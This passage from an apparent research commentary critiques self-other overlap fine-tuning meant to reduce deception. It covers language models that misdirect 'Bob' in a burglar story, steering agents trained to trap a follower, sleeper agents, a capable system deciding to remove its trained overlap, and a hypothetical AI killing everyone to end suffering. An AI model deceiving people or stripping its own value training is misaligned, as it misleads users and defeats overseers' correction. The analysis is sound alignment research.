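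Swapping activations would be a more direct test. An experimenter could run the original Mistral on the burglar story but replace its activity at layer 19 with activity from a matching story in which the model chooses a room for itself. If the answer became honest, the difference between self and other at that layer would be supporting the deception. Restoring the lost difference in the trained model should then bring the deception back. No one seems to have published either test, and independent replications of the original results are hard to find.

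### Agents that trap a follower

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested their idea on the small steering networks described earlier. A blue agent receives information about which of two landmarks is the goal, while a red agent doesn't and so follows the blue one. The red agent becomes trapped if it reaches the wrong landmark. The researchers trained blue agents of the same design with different rewards. Honest agents earned rewards for approaching the goal. Deceptive agents also earned rewards when the red agent was near the wrong landmark, so they learned to lead it there before going to the goal.

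The honest agents had higher average self-other overlap. This average alone distinguished the two kinds of agent with 94% accuracy when taken over 100–500 episodes, and with 100% accuracy over more than 500. All the blue agents had the same architecture, so the difference must have come from training.

However, "self" and "other" have unusual meanings here. In the self case, the red agent is out of range, and the inputs for its position are zero. In the other case, the program changes those inputs to place the red agent within range. The network never represents the red agent doing what the blue agent does. The measure only records how much the blue agent's network activity changes when the red agent comes into range.

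Suppose a neuron's activation is $g + wp$, where $g$ depends on the goal and $p$ on the red agent's position. If $p$ is 0 when the red agent is out of range and 0.5 when it is in range, the squared difference is $0.25w^2$. An honest agent goes to the goal whether or not anyone follows, so it doesn't need $p$, and $w$ can be close to 0. A deceptive agent has to track its follower. If its $w$ is 2, the squared difference is 1. An agent that ignored others completely would have perfect self-other overlap by this measure. The high accuracy may therefore reflect the less surprising fact that deceptive agents track their victims.

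The researchers next applied SOO fine-tuning to deceptive agents for 10,000 episodes, using the loss

$$L = \text{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}) + \text{MSE}(v, v_{\text{old}}),$$

where the $A$s are the activations of both hidden layers, $v$ is the agent's chosen velocity and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity that the original deceptive agent would have chosen from the same input. The second term is there to preserve the agent's skills.

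It is hard to tell whether a movement is deceptive because both landmarks may lie in the same direction. The researchers counted a movement as deceptive if the red agent was in range, the blue agent moved towards the wrong landmark faster than some threshold, and the two landmarks lay in sufficiently different directions. They repeated the count for many thresholds, and for most of them the fine-tuned agents behaved more like the honest agents than the deceptive ones.

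This result is impressive because the agents still earned rewards for deception throughout fine-tuning. But the penalty could have worked by making them less responsive to the red agent, and they can't deliberately trap the red agent if they don't detect it following them. A better test would have the same agent play both roles, so that it could represent the red agent's situation as one it had been in.

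### Would Bob get the answer he needs?

Critics of the method point out that an AI system often has to treat people differently from itself. If someone wants a coffee, the system should bring that person a coffee, not get one for itself. The burglar test can't reveal this kind of mistake because Bob and the model have the same object as their goal, so the honest answer to Bob is also the answer the model would give itself.

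A test could distinguish honesty from self-other merging if the model wanted the espresso machine and Bob wanted the plastic fork. An honest model would direct Bob to the fork, while a model that had merged Bob with itself would direct him to the espresso machine. Neither version of the study reports such a test. The steady MT-Bench scores are somewhat reassuring, because a model that often confused its users' wishes with its own would presumably answer their requests badly.

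The loss also doesn't specify which answer the two cases should share. Suppose a model names the room with the expensive object when $b + d$ is positive, where $b$ is the same whoever receives the answer, and $d$ is 1 when the recipient is the model itself and −1 when it is a rival. Squared error pushes the two values of $d$ towards each other by equal amounts, so in this simple case they meet at 0 and the answer depends only on $b$.

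| | Answer to itself | Answer to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.5$, before | 1.5 (right room) | −0.5 (wrong room) |
| $b = 0.5$, after | 0.5 (right room) | 0.5 (right room) |
| $b = -0.5$, before | 0.5 (right room) | −1.5 (wrong room) |
| $b = -0.5$, after | −0.5 (wrong room) | −0.5 (wrong room) |

In a chat model trained to answer questions, $b$ is probably positive, because Bob has asked where the object is and the direct answer is the right room. If so, SOO fine-tuning mainly removes an obstacle to the honesty that the model had already learned. A model with a stronger tendency to withhold valuable information might respond differently. An easy check would be to ask the fine-tuned models where they would go to steal the object themselves, but the researchers don't report doing this.

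Carauleanu and colleagues also consider the related danger that a model might deceive itself and so sincerely pass on something false. They argue that false beliefs would probably harm its performance. This is plausible for facts a model often needs, such as where things are, but less convincing for beliefs that rarely affect performance, such as those about its own motives. They also worry that a model could become incoherent on the prompts used in training, and suggest adding paraphrases and translations to prevent this.

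### Keeping useful distinctions

A model that could no longer tell itself from others would be useless for many tasks, so the researchers included the story in which Bob and the model saw the same object in different rooms. After training, Mistral and Gemma still always named the room where Bob thought the object was, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time, down from 100%.

So the models had not completely lost the distinction between themselves and Bob. But the test is easy, because the story says which room Bob explored and what he saw there. A model can find the answer by looking for Bob's name, without comparing his beliefs with its own. CalmeRys, the model with the largest fall in deception, also did slightly worse on this test.

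The researchers tried to protect useful distinctions in language models by training only one layer's output on prompts about a specific task. They expect larger experiments to add a term that preserves general ability, like the one in the steering agents' loss. Another option would be to adapt the loss Zhu and colleagues used to align a video model with a robot arm, because a model can't satisfy that loss by making everything similar.

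The risk could grow if researchers apply the method beyond stories about Bob. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest using the labels "assistant" and "user" as self and other, hoping to change a chat model's behaviour more broadly. But training a model to represent the two labels more similarly might erase the internal signal that some chat models use to recognise their own messages. A model that can't distinguish its own plans from a user's instructions might be more honest in some situations and easier to manipulate in others.

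### Would the overlap last?

Byrnes's argument that learning removes mistaken spillover between self and other also applies here. During SOO fine-tuning, the penalty maintains the overlap. Later training lacks that penalty, so if it rewards a model for treating itself and others differently, gradient descent can rebuild the difference. A few minutes of training on a small number of added weights produced the effect, so a similar amount might remove it. Anyone with access to the model could also delete the added weights, which would restore the original model exactly.

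Carauleanu and colleagues hope that larger models, which reason more coherently, will apply the honesty they have learned to new situations. They propose testing this on "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to hide bad behaviour until a particular signal appears, but they don't report doing so. They also don't report continuing to train the steering agents with the deceptive reward but without the penalty, which would have shown how quickly the trapping returned.

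A very capable system might also notice the overlap and decide to remove it. Supporters of the approach reply that every method of shaping an AI's values faces this problem. Some add that a system that cared about others' survival as much as its own would want any successor it built to share that concern. Critics doubt that overlap would guarantee good behaviour even if it lasted. A system that found human suffering unpleasant might learn to ignore it, or might end it by painlessly killing everyone. Supporters accept that the system's other incentives would also have to favour good outcomes.

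### What trained overlap reveals about ordinary overlap

The experiments show that a transformer's architecture doesn't fix how much its representations of self and other overlap. Activity for "you" and "Bob" differed before the fine-tuning, and in at least some layers it differed less afterwards, although the architecture was the same. As its design already suggested, the transformer doesn't have to represent self and other identically in those layers.

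But the penalty rewards similarity directly, so even complete success would not explain how overlap arises without the penalty. The reversed finger training likewise did not explain the origin of mirror neurons.

Success also would not show that models with more ordinary overlap are more honest. Researchers could test that by measuring overlap in models that have never had SOO fine-tuning, using a score that corrects for the size and general similarity of their activations, and comparing it with how often the models deceive. The only such comparison so far comes from the steering agents, and its overlap measure may have tracked attention instead.

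Researchers could also run the burglar test on the model copies proposed earlier, some trained on matched states of self and other and some on unmatched ones. If the matched copies developed more overlap, the test would show whether overlap from correlated experience also makes a model more honest.
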